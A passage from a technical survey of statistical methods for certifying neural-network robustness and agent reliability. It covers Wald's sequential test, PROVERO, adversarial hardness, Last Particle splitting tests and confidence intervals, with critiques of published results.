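Saving samples matters more when each one costs money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It uses the test for regression testing, which checks whether a change to the agent's prompt, tools or underlying model has made it worse. The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical input, so the failure probability is defined over repeated runs, without a noise model. Bhardwaj considers a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each. At $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, one check of the suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

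In Bhardwaj's worked example, the agent should succeed 90% of the time, and the test should detect a fall to 80%. The allowed error rates are 5% for a false alarm and 10% for a missed regression. A fixed-size test needs about 109 trials. By Wald's formula, a sequential test needs about 54 on average, whether the agent is still at 90% or has fallen to 80%. Bhardwaj reports 52 and 34, but the 34 appears to be an arithmetic error.

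The saving was larger in the experiments. Across four models and three kinds of task, the sequential test stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed-size test, and the average cost of a check fell from about 29 cents to 6 cents. But every agent passed every trial, which is why the number of trials did not vary. This is the easiest case for a sequential test, and there was no fall in the pass rate for either test to miss. The experiments therefore confirm that the sequential test saves money in clear cases, but provide no evidence about how it performs when the result is close.

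Bhardwaj also proposes saving more trials by starting Λ at a nonzero value based on results from an earlier version of the agent. If those results no longer apply, this can multiply the error rate by up to e raised to the absolute value of the starting point. A starting value of 1.6 could turn a 5% error rate into almost 25%. The earlier results are most likely to be out of date when the agent has just changed, which is when people run regression tests.

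### How PROVERO works

Baluta and colleagues wanted a test that needed few samples when p is far from the threshold, where Wald's test with a narrow gap uses more than necessary. Their tool, PROVERO, starts with wide-gap tests and moves to narrower gaps only if the earlier tests are inconclusive. They describe it as similar to earlier sequential sampling plans, except that it delays the tests that need the most samples for as long as possible.

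PROVERO must meet a definition of soundness that has a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. In the terms used for Wald's test, θ is the acceptable value, θ + η is the critical level, and both error rates equal δ.

The basic component is a routine called TESTER, which takes two failure probabilities, θ₁ < θ₂, and an error rate. It draws N inputs, computes the share that fail, p̂, and compares that share with a boundary t between θ₁ and θ₂. It returns "Yes" if p̂ is at or below t and "No" if p̂ is above it. Two mistakes are possible. If p is θ₁, the observed share might land above t, and if p is θ₂, it might land at or below t. Write η₁ for the distance from θ₁ up to t, and η₂ for the distance from t up to θ₂. The Chernoff bounds for the two mistakes are

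e^(−Nη₁²/(3θ₁)) and e^(−Nη₂²/(2θ₂)).

Both have to be at most δ. The smallest N that achieves this puts t where the two bounds are equal, which gives

N = [(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)²] ln(1/δ).

Because the gap is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of draws TESTER needs, at least when the gap is small compared with θ₂. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, calling TESTER directly on θ and θ + η would take about 4.6 million draws.

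PROVERO postpones that decision. It first tests a "proving interval", where θ₁ and θ₂ are both at or below θ. A "Yes" is evidence against p > θ₂, and therefore against p > θ, so PROVERO can certify the network. A "No" is inconclusive because p might still lie between θ₁ and θ. PROVERO then tests a "refuting interval", where both ends are at or above θ + η. A "No" is evidence against p ≤ θ₁, so PROVERO can refuse to certify the network, while a "Yes" is inconclusive.

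The first intervals are as wide as possible. With θ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the proving interval runs from 0 to 0.1 and the refuting interval from 0.101 to 1. If neither gives an answer, PROVERO halves both by moving the outer end towards the threshold, so the next pair is 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.101 to about 0.55. It repeats this until the intervals are no wider than η, and then calls TESTER on θ and θ + η.

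When θ₁ is 0, the boundary t is also 0, so the first proving test returns "Yes" only if there are no failures. It is then the familiar failure-free rule, but it uses (2/θ) ln(1/δ) draws, twice as many as necessary. A network that never fails is certified after about 150 draws, compared with 4,100 in Wald's test.

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the idea with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, using hand-picked intervals instead of repeated halving. The proving interval, 0.03 to 0.06, takes about 2,140 draws at a 1% error rate and has its boundary at 0.044. About 30% of the draws fail, far above the boundary, so TESTER returns "No" and PROVERO continues. The refuting interval, 0.15 to 0.25, takes about 875 draws and has its boundary at 0.199. The observed share is again far above the boundary, so TESTER returns "No", which is now the final answer.

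They report that a "No" in this case takes 4,246 samples. Their estimation baseline would take 55 million, about 13,000 times as many. Wald's test needs only about half of the 4,246 at p = 0.3, partly because each call to TESTER draws new inputs and ignores the earlier ones, whereas Λ accumulates evidence from every draw.

Near the threshold, PROVERO has to go through every interval. With these settings, the formulas give about 15 million draws for a complete run, which is still below the baseline but far more than the 1.9 million that Wald's test averages in its worst case.

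### Keeping the error rate under control

Each call to TESTER can give a wrong answer, so a procedure that makes many calls has more chances of error. PROVERO limits this risk with a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If a run can make at most n calls, and each has an error rate of δ/n, the whole run has an error rate of at most δ.

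Halving keeps n small. In the example there are at most 18 calls, and PROVERO's formula allows for slightly more than 19, so each call gets an error rate of about 0.0005. The number of draws is proportional to the logarithm of the reciprocal of the error rate, which rises from 4.6 to about 7.6, so each call takes only about 64% more draws than it would at an error rate of 0.01.

The proof has a gap, so the test can fail good networks more often than its guarantee allows. The first of the two Chernoff bounds holds in this form only when η₁ is not much larger than θ₁, and the widest refuting intervals violate that condition. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, settings that Baluta and colleagues use, the first refuting interval runs from 0.002 to 1. The formula gives only 16 or 17 draws, and a single failure among them is enough for a "No". A network with p exactly 0.001 should get a "Yes" at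 least 99% of the time, but it would get a "No" at this first step about 1.6% of the time. The guarantee against certifying a bad network still holds because it uses the second bound, which does not need that condition.

### Results on 38 networks

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 networks trained on MNIST, the handwritten digits, with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and on five much larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Varying the image and the size of the perturbation gave 36,971 test cases. The time limit was 600 seconds per case for MNIST and 2,000 seconds for ImageNet. All runs used δ = 0.01, and the savings relative to the estimation baseline were as follows:

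| Networks | θ | η | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 27 times |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 687 times |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.001 | 74 times |

The number of samples the baseline needs grows with 1/η², from about 550,000 at η = 0.01 to 55 million at η = 0.001. PROVERO averaged about 80,000 samples in the setting where it used 687 times fewer than the baseline.

These large savings don't show that PROVERO usually stops early. The first proving interval has width θ, and PROVERO skips any interval no wider than η. In all three settings θ is at most η, so by the published algorithm PROVERO never tried a proving interval. It could stop early only to refuse a certificate, and every "Yes" required a complete run. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the formulas give about 83,100 samples for a complete run, and Baluta and colleagues report a median of 83,121. At least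 half of the runs therefore reached the final call, so most of the 687-fold saving must come from something other than early stopping, such as a looser bound in the baseline.

PROVERO gave no verdict in fewer than 5% of the MNIST cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases. It is unclear how this could happen, since TESTER as published has a single boundary and every observed share falls on one side or the other. Baluta and colleagues describe an implementation that has two cut-offs and returns "None" for anything between them, but their formulas make the cut-offs equal.

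They also compared PROVERO with ERAN, a worst-case verifier. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the perturbation exceeded 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. PROVERO finished all the inconclusive cases in time and reached a verdict in over 95% of them. A "Yes" from PROVERO is a much weaker statement than a "Yes" from ERAN, though, so the comparison mainly shows that PROVERO can reach its weaker verdict on networks where ERAN cannot reach one.

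### Adversarial hardness

A yes-or-no test can also produce a graded measure if the evaluator repeats it. Baluta and colleagues fix θ and η at 0.001 and run PROVERO on the same image at different noise sizes. The largest noise size that still gets a "Yes" is the image's "adversarial hardness". A higher value means the noise has to be larger before more than about one in a thousand random draws fail.

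They compared this measure with two attacks that use a network's gradients to look for failing inputs. One is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. They ran PGD at 30 distances to find the smallest one at which it succeeded. For each network, they then computed the correlation between this distance and adversarial hardness over 25 images. The correlation averaged 0.858 over all networks for PGD and 0.844 for the second attack, by Carlini and Wagner.

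This relationship is surprisingly close, given that hardness comes from random sampling and the attacks use directed search. The correlation was weaker for some of the large networks and lowest for the ImageNet network Inception-v3, at 0.58 for PGD and 0.49 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Baluta and colleagues suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. The correlations do not directly test this use, because each is calculated across images within one network. A network could have a high correlation across its images and still be much easier to attack than another network with the same average hardness.

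Adversarial hardness is an estimate, in units of noise size, and its accuracy depends on all the tests used to compute it. PROVERO's 99% confidence applies to each test separately, although Baluta and colleagues write that the estimate is close to the true value with 99% probability because PROVERO is sound. With the 11 noise sizes they used in their main MNIST runs, the chance that at least one verdict is wrong could be as high as 11%. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence in all 11 verdicts can run each test at an error rate of 0.01/11, which takes about a third more samples per test.

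If the main concern is overstating the hardness, a solution that takes less computation is to test the noise sizes in increasing order and stop at the first "No". This overstates the hardness only if PROVERO wrongly answers "Yes" at the first noise size where p exceeds θ + η, which happens with probability at most 1%. The risk of understating the hardness still grows with the number of tests, because a wrong "No" at any smaller size ends the search. Even if every verdict is correct, the result is approximate. PROVERO may answer either way where p is between 0.001 and 0.002, so the hardness can fall anywhere in the corresponding range of noise sizes.

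The same problem affects any suite of tests. With 50 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92% if the tests are independent. Bhardwaj handles this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the m test results from strongest evidence to weakest and holds the first to a limit of α/m, the second to α/(m − 1), and so on. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below α.

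### What a certificate says about attackers

An attacker needs only the nearest failing input, however rare such inputs are. Webb and colleagues concede this objection, and Baluta and colleagues also raise it. Baluta and colleagues reply partly with the example of randomized smoothing, but that example does not answer the objection for a network that classifies each input once.

Nobody has a reliable way to measure the distance to the nearest failing input in a large network. An attack provides only an upper limit, which drops whenever someone invents a better attack. A worst-case verifier provides a lower limit, but on large networks it often runs out of time or returns no answer. Adversarial hardness requires no knowledge of the network's internals and correlates well with the distances that current attacks find. Baluta and colleagues warn that it is a different quantity from the distance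 to the nearest failing input, and they present it as a complement to attacks.

Experiments by Pham and colleagues suggest that this warning deserves more weight than the correlation. They ran both their search engine and Wald's test on 2,494 tasks, most of them about robustness. The search found violations in about 1,000 tasks. With the acceptable and bad failure probabilities set to 0.005 and 0.015, Wald's test rejected only 214 tasks, so more than three quarters of those with a known violation passed. For one MNIST network, the search found a failing input within 0.1 of the original for 89 of 99 images, but all 99 passed Wald's test.

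Two other MNIST networks in the same experiments have the same architecture, but one was trained to resist PGD attacks. The search broke 91 of 95 images for the ordinary network and only 10 of 100 for the resistant one. Wald's test passed 92 of the 95 and 98 of the 100, so someone who saw only the test results would think the networks were about equally robust. A pass at a single noise size and a critical level of around 1% is almost no evidence that a network resists attacks. Adversarial hardness might distinguish the two networks better, since it varies the noise size and uses a stricter threshold.

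Lowering the critical level to catch rarer failures requires more network calls. With independent draws, ruling out a failure probability of one in a hundred million at a 1% error rate takes about 460 million calls, even if none of them produces a failure.

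## Testing for very rare failures with splitting

The number of network calls needed for a test on independent draws grows in proportion to 1/p_c. At p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.01, the failure-free rule needs about 46 billion calls. These would take more than 100 years at 70.9 milliseconds per input, the time Baluta and colleagues report for one large image classifier.

Whatever its stopping rule, a test that certifies a network after n failure-free draws needs n to be at least about ln(1/α)/p_c, as in the failure-free rule. This limit also applies to Wald's test and PROVERO, because they too use only whether each independent draw fails.

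A noisy image that scores −0.3 came much closer to misclassification than one that scores −9, but a test that only counts failures ignores this difference. The 2021 test by Tit and colleagues uses it by replacing independent draws with the Last Particle algorithm, a form of adaptive multi-level splitting.

### The Last Particle algorithm

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, who were interested in digital watermarks, presented the algorithm in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (2011). A disc player will not copy a file if it detects a watermark, so it should almost never detect one in an unmarked file. Manufacturers claimed a false-alarm probability of 10⁻¹², and checking this with independent samples would take about a trillion unmarked files.

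Applied to a classifier, the test has three settings: the number of particles N, the maximum number of rounds m, and the number of moves t used to make each new particle. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N particles from the noise model and compute their scores.
2. Find the lowest score. In round k, call this level L_k.
3. If L_k is above zero, the network misclassifies all N particles. Stop and refuse the certificate.
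4. If L_k is not above zero and this is round m, stop and certify the network.
5. Otherwise, discard the lowest particle, replace it with a new one that scores above L_k, and go back to step 2.

To make the new particle, the algorithm copies one of the others at random and moves the copy t times, rejecting any move that would take its score to L_k or below. Suppose N is 2 and the particles score −7.2 and −5.1. The first level is the lower score, −7.2. The algorithm discards the particle with that score, copies the other, and moves the copy while keeping its score above −7.2. If the copy ends with a score of −6.0, the second level is −6.0.

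The moves use a simpler rule than general Metropolis–Hastings moves because Tit and colleagues represent each particle by a vector g of independent standard normal numbers. The proposal is

g_new = (g + a·w)/√(1 + a²),

where w is a fresh vector of standard normal numbers and a sets the size of the move. The numerator has variance 1 + a² in each coordinate, and the division brings it back to 1. The proposal therefore preserves the noise distribution, and the algorithm only has to check the score. For uniform noise in a box of half-width ε, it converts each normal number g_i to a pixel value x_i + ε(2Φ(g_i) − 1), where x_i is the clean pixel and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

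Each round takes t network calls. Tit and colleagues compare their test with the 2018 method of Webb and colleagues, which moves every particle at every level. The older method typically uses about 1,000 particles and 1,000 moves, while theirs uses 2 particles and 50 moves, so they estimate that it needs four orders of magnitude fewer network calls. That is the reduction per round. Over a whole run, it is closer to a factor of 3,000, because the older method reaches a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in about 10 levels, while the new test may take 64 rounds. Most of the reduction comes from using so few particles, which is possible only because the test does not need a precise estimate.

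### Why the number of rounds has a Poisson distribution

The guarantee depends on how fast the levels rise. For any level ℓ, define

Λ(ℓ) = −ln P(s(X) > ℓ).

This is about 2.3 at the level that one draw in ten exceeds, and about 23 at the level that one draw in 10¹⁰ exceeds. At ℓ = 0 it equals −ln p, because a draw that exceeds zero is a failure.

For a random draw X, Λ(s(X)) exceeds a number u exactly when s(X) is in the top fraction e^(−u) of all scores, which happens with probability e^(−u). So Λ(s(X)) has an exponential distribution with mean 1. This holds for any network, as long as the scores vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero.

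The N particles give N independent exponential values. Their minimum, Λ(L₁), exceeds u exactly when all of them do, which has probability e^(−Nu), so Λ(L₁) is exponential with mean 1/N.

Once the algorithm has replaced the lowest particle, all N particles are ideally independent draws from the noise model restricted to scores above L₁. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so when a value exceeds Λ(L₁), the excess is again exponential with mean 1. The step in Λ from L₁ to the next level is therefore also exponential with mean 1/N, and the same holds in every later round.

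Points separated by independent exponential steps with mean 1/N form a Poisson process of rate N. The number of points within a given distance of the start has a Poisson distribution, with a mean of N times the distance. Failures begin at a distance of −ln p. If M is the number of levels at or below zero, then M is Poisson with mean

λ = −N ln p = N ln(1/p).

The test certifies the network when it completes m rounds without the lowest particle rising above zero, which means that M is at least m. Hence

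P(certify) = P(M ≥ m) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^j / j!, summed over j = 0, …, m − 1.

Guyader and colleagues proved the Poisson result, and Tit and colleagues turned it into a test. The same probability can also be written as an integral,

P(certify) = (1/(m − 1)!) ∫ t^(m−1) e^(−t) dt, taken from 0 to λ,

where t is just the variable of integration. Tit and colleagues print t^m instead of t^(m−1), but this is a misprint, and the values of m they list agree with the correct form.

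Neither the size of the network nor the number of pixels appears in the formula. They matter only because they can make it harder to produce an independent new particle, and a finite number of moves only approximates independence. Guyader and colleagues checked the approximation on a watermark detector with 20-dimensional inputs and a known false-alarm probability of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. When they used 20 moves per new particle, the spread of their estimates over 100 runs matched the theory with as few as 10 particles. They describe this as an extremely regular case and expect others to be more difficult.

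### Choosing the number of rounds

As before, the cap α only has to be checked at p = p_c. The evaluator chooses the smallest m for which

P(Poisson(N ln(1/p_c)) ≥ m) ≤ α.

For p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, α = 0.01 and N = 2, the Poisson mean is 2 × 23.03 = 46.05. The probability of false certification would be 1.01% with m = 63, slightly above α, and is 0.71% with m = 64, so the test runs for up to 64 rounds. With N = 20, the mean is 460.5 and m is 512.

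In each case, m is the average number of rounds at p_c plus a margin for random variation. By the normal approximation to the Poisson distribution, the margin is about 2.33√m when α is 0.01. For N = 2, the average is 46 rounds and the margin is 18. For N = 20, the average is 461 and the margin is about 51.

Because m depends on the logarithm of p_c, it grows slowly as the critical level falls. With two particles, lowering p_c from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ raises m from 64 to 167. With 40 moves per round, the test at 10⁻¹⁰ takes at most about 2,600 network calls, compared with 46 billion for independent draws.

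Certifying a network always takes all m rounds, but a fragile network usually fails the test much sooner. If p is 0.01 and N is 2, the lowest particle passes zero after about ten rounds on average.

### Power and the number of particles

With N = 2 the test has low power unless p is far below the critical level. The Poisson formula gives the following probabilities of certification for p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 0.01:

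| True failure probability | N = 2, m = 64 | N = 20, m = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 4% | 41% |
| 10⁻¹² | 13% | 96% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 31% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 96% | over 99.9% |

A network with p = 10⁻¹² has a failure probability a hundred times lower than required, yet it fails the two-particle test 87% of the time. To pass 96% of the time, it would need a failure probability ten million times lower than required.

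More particles let the test distinguish values of p that are closer together. The count M has mean N ln(1/p) and standard deviation √(N ln(1/p)), so M/N estimates ln(1/p) with a standard deviation of √(ln(1/p)/N). At p = 10⁻¹⁰, this standard deviation is 3.4 for N = 2, which corresponds to a factor of 30 in p, and 1.07 for N = 20, which corresponds to a factor of 2.9. The test with N = 20 needs eight times as many rounds as the test with N = 2. Certifying a network whose failure probability is a tenth of the allowed limit, with 95% probability, would take about 70 particles and 1,700 rounds.

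At p = 10⁻¹², the splitting test with 20 particles would certify a network 96% of the time with about 20,000 calls, assuming 40 moves per round are enough. The failure-free rule would certify it 95.5% of the time after 46 billion calls. The failure-free rule is still more powerful for networks closer to p_c. At p = 10⁻¹¹, it would certify a network 63% of the time, compared with 41% for the splitting test.

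The same algorithm can estimate p, but estimation needs far more particles than testing. If the lowest particle passes zero after M levels, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^M. Guyader and colleagues show that its relative variance is p^(−1/N) − 1. For N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard deviation is about 316 times p, so the estimate is useless. A relative error of 10% requires about 2,300 particles and 53,000 rounds. A test with two particles and 64 rounds can still cap the risk of false certification at 1%, although many good networks will fail it.

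### What "complete" and "not sound" mean

Tit and colleagues describe their procedure as complete but not sound. These terms come from formal verification, and here they refer to the worst-case property that no input in the neighbourhood fails. A complete procedure always certifies a network that satisfies this property, and a sound one never certifies a network that violates it.

The test is complete because it withholds a certificate only when it has found N failing inputs. If no failing inputs exist, the lowest score can never rise above zero, so the run always reaches round m, however badly the particles move. Completeness is easy to achieve, though, since a procedure that certified every network would also be complete.

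The test can certify a network that has failing inputs, so it is not sound. When the failure probability p is at or above the threshold p_c, the test certifies the network with probability at most α. When p is positive but below p_c, that probability can be close to 1. The certificate is then wrong in the worst-case sense, even though the hypothesis test has worked correctly.

Tit and colleagues also bound the overall probability of an unsound certificate when p varies from case to case. The bound is α + (1 − α)q, where q is the probability that p is positive but below p_c. If q is 20% and α is 0.01, the bound is about 21%, and nearly all of it comes from q, so reducing α would hardly help. Lowering p_c helps if few cases have a positive p below the new level, and splitting makes a lower p_c computationally practical.

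Baluta and colleagues use "sound" differently: under their definition, refusing a network with p ≤ θ also counts as an error.

The published algorithm can certify a network even after finding an input that fails. With N = 2, for example, one particle may be misclassified while the other still scores below zero at round m. Certifying the network is reasonable in a test of p against p_c, since one failing input does not show that p is above p_c. An evaluator who wants a substitute for worst-case verification would do better to refuse the certificate as soon as any particle or proposed move fails. This change would keep the test complete, could only make false certification rarer, and would need no extra network calls because the algorithm already computes these scores.

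### Results on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used 45 small neural networks to compress a two-gigabyte table of steering advice. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "weak left" or "strong right".

Tit and colleagues checked five properties on every network, for a total of 225 cases. They used N = 2, t = 40 and p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰, and compared the verdicts with those of ERAN in its complete mode, with a limit of 600 seconds per case.

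| | ERAN certified | ERAN rejected | ERAN gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test certified | 107 | 9 | 2 |
| Test refused | 0 | 103 | 4 |

The test caught 103 of the 112 violations ERAN had found. This is more informative than the zero in the table, which follows from completeness and would be there even if the particles had moved badly. The test also refused to certify four of the six cases that ERAN left open. Those refusals are conclusive because each comes with failing inputs, but the certificates for the other two cases are only statistical.

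The test certified the nine remaining violations in all ten runs. Tit and colleagues attribute this to p_c not being low enough, meaning that the failing regions had probabilities below 10⁻⁵⁰. This is hard to believe for a network with five inputs. If the noise is uniform over a five-dimensional box, a cube holding 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume has sides 10⁻¹⁰ as long as the box's. Neural networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and could not reliably distinguish points inside such a cube. A thin region could be longer in some directions, but it would have to be even narrower in others.

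Two explanations are more likely. One is that the particles settled in a part of the box away from the failing region, in which case neither the Poisson formula nor the cap α applies. Repeating the run might not reveal this, because the particles could get stuck in the same place each time. The other is that some of the violations were borderline and depended on rounding. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this problem in formal verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the input constraints only within a small tolerance, which could make a property that held appear violated. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the constraints exactly.

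Formal verifiers have also improved since ERAN left six cases open. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that a verifier called nnenum decided all 186 cases in the competition's standard ACAS Xu set, proving that the property holds in 139 and finding violations in 47. The set covers four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each. For networks this small, an evaluator can now usually get an exact answer and has little reason to accept a statistical one.

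Larger networks are harder to verify, but verifiers have made progress on them too. The winning tool in 2026 decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Ladner and colleagues also report results for the same tool on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make robustness provable. With 1,000 seconds per case, it ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 cases overall and on 14% of the cases for one of the networks.

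### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared their test with DeepPoly, a faster verifier in the ERAN package that is sound but not complete. They used four networks, uniform noise of half-width ε, N = 2, t = 40 and p_c = 10⁻³⁵.

| ε | Certified by DeepPoly | Certified by the test | DeepPoly time | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.69 s | 1.04 s |
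| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.92 s | 1.03 s |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.13 s | 1.00 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.84 s | 0.96 s |

DeepPoly certifies only robust images, so its percentage is a lower limit on the share of images that are robust in the worst case. The test certifies every robust image, even if the particles move badly, so its percentage is an upper limit. At ε = 0.015 the two limits are fairly close. At ε = 0.1 the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 85%, and the results do not show whether the gap comes from DeepPoly failing to certify robust images or the test certifying images that are not robust.

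The test gets slightly faster as the noise increases because more images fail early. Ten runs on the same image always gave the same verdict, so luck had little influence on the results, but the verdicts in the nine disputed ACAS Xu cases were just as consistent.

For ImageNet they used 100 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks, with N = 2, t = 20 and p_c = 10⁻¹⁵:

| Network | ε | Average calls per image | Average time | Certified |
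|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 1,388 | 20.8 s | 71% |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 1,274 | 18.7 s | 64% |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 1,037 | 14.5 s | 50% |
| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 1,537 | 33.9 s | 81% |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 1,434 | 31.4 s | 71% |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 1,160 | 25.5 s | 59% |

With independent draws, certifying one image at this level and α = 0.01 would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ calls, so the experiment shows that the test is practical on large networks. It gives much less evidence that the certificates are correct, because Tit and colleagues had no verifier to compare with on ImageNet. The refusals show that ResNet50 has failing inputs within 0.02 of at least 19 of the 100 images. For the other 81, the claim that p is below 10⁻¹⁵ depends on 20 moves being enough to produce a nearly independent particle in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

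### When a false refusal does harm

A false refusal happens when the test fails to certify a network with p below p_c. Tit and colleagues call this "not a bad event", because the network has failing inputs and so does not qualify for a worst-case certificate.

This makes sense for the critical levels in most of their experiments. A camera that took a billion pictures a second for the age of the universe would produce about 4 × 10²⁶ pictures, so a failure probability of 10⁻³⁵ has no practical meaning as a rate of accidents. Evaluators who choose p_c = 10⁻³⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰ are trying to get as close as possible to worst-case verification, and refusing a network with rare failures serves that purpose.

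It is different if p_c is the level of risk someone has decided to accept. Suppose a manufacturer's limit is 10⁻¹⁰ and its network has p = 10⁻¹². The network meets the requirement by a wide margin, yet the two-particle test will probably reject it. The manufacturer may then spend money on retraining it, or keep using an older, less reliable system. The test could also mislead someone choosing between a network at 10⁻¹² and one at 10⁻⁸, since it would probably reject both, although the first is ten thousand times less likely to fail.

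Frequent false refusals also tempt evaluators to run the test again. With N = 2 and m = 64, a network at p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ has a 0.7% chance of passing each run and a 3.5% chance of passing at least one of five. An evaluator who expects to need several runs should fix their number in advance and combine them. Independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count, so the total from ten runs with two particles has, in theory, the same distribution as the count from one run with 20. The evaluator continues each run until its lowest particle passes zero, adds up the levels reached, and certifies the network if the total reaches 512. Doing the runs in parallel also helps with a limitation that Tit and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a single run makes poor use of a graphics processor because it replaces one particle at a time.

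## Interval methods that give both an estimate and a decision

The splitting test that Tit and colleagues published in 2021 returns a number along with its verdict. If the test does not certify the network, the number is an estimate of the failure probability p, but with two particles this estimate is far too rough to use. If the test does certify the network, the number is the critical level p_c, which the evaluator already knew. A confidence interval is better for both estimating and testing, because its width shows how precisely p is known and the evaluator can compare its upper end with any critical level. An evaluator who uses one therefore has less need to choose between the two.

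### Every interval contains a test

A confidence interval is the set of values that a test would not reject. Suppose an evaluator tests every candidate value of p from 0 to 1, each at error rate α, and keeps those that are not rejected. This set excludes the true p only if the test wrongly rejects it, which happens with probability at most α.

An upper confidence bound also gives a test. Let U be a bound that falls below p with probability at most α, and suppose we certify the network whenever U < p_c. If p is at or above p_c, we certify the network only when U falls below p. The probability of false certification is therefore at most α, as in any level-α test.

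For independent draws, the standard bounds are those that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After K failures in n draws, U is the value at which K or fewer failures would have probability exactly α:

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ K) = α.

With no failures, this becomes (1 − U)^n = α, which is the failure-free rule. With 4 failures in 10,000 draws, the estimate is 0.0004 and the 95% upper bound is 0.00092, so the network passes at a critical level of 0.001 but not at 0.0005. Readers can test any number of critical levels without raising the error rate, because a false certificate at any level requires the same event, U < p.

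The usual two-sided 95% interval for the same data runs from 0.00011 to 0.00102, so it would not support a certificate at 0.001. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a certificate needs only the upper end. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the interval is for before choosing which kind to use.

Clopper-Pearson bounds are conservative, although statisticians call them exact. K can take only n + 1 values, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and the error rate is below α for nearly every p. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) closes this gap by using a random number in the calculation. The error rate is then exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other valid bound excludes wrong values more often.

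Randomized bounds are awkward for certificates. With 100 draws, no failures and α = 0.001, the ordinary upper bound is 0.067, so no network can pass at a critical level of 0.05. The randomized bound lets a network that never fails pass about 17% of the time, depending only on the random number. Two evaluators with identical results could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and one who disliked the verdict might be tempted to draw the number again.

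### Intervals from a splitting count

In the ideal case, the Last Particle algorithm's level count, M, has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p), so an interval for the Poisson mean gives an interval for ln p. Huber and Schott (2011) derive the same distribution for a related algorithm in *Random construction of interpolating sets for high dimensional integration* and point out that it allows an exact interval.

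Suppose N is 100 and M is 2,300. The exact 95% limits for the mean are about 2,207 and 2,396. Dividing by 100 puts ln(1/p) between 22.07 and 23.96, so p is between 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The central value, e⁻²³, is about 10⁻¹⁰, and the interval extends a factor of 2.6 below it and 2.5 above it. Bachoc, Bachouch and Lenôtre (2014), in *Hastings-Metropolis algorithm on Markov chains for small-probability estimation*, who studied neutrons passing through radiation shields, use a simpler approximation:

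p̂ × exp(±1.96 √(ln(1/p̂)/N)).

Here it gives a factor of about 2.6 either way.

*Moving Particles* (Walter, 2014) gives a similar formula based on an approximation for N ≥ 10 and p ≤ 10⁻³. The formula is unsafe for certificates when there are as few as 10 particles. The estimate (1 − 1/N)^M is correct on average, but only because occasional large overestimates balance many underestimates, and the formula does not account for this. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and N is 10, the upper end of the nominal 95% interval falls below p in about 14% of runs instead of 2.5%. The exact Poisson limits avoid the problem and are just as easy to compute.

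A very wide interval can still decide a test. If a run with two particles ends after 80 levels, the exact 98% interval for p extends from about 3 × 10⁻²³ to 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Few people would consider that an estimate, but its upper end is a 99% upper bound on p and lies far below a threshold of p_c = 10⁻¹⁰. The 2021 test makes an equivalent comparison. With this threshold and α = 0.01, it certifies once the run completes 64 rounds, which is the smallest number that puts the 99% upper bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

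Like the test, these intervals assume ideal moves, and Bachoc and colleagues describe theirs as the intervals for infinitely many moves.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary interval

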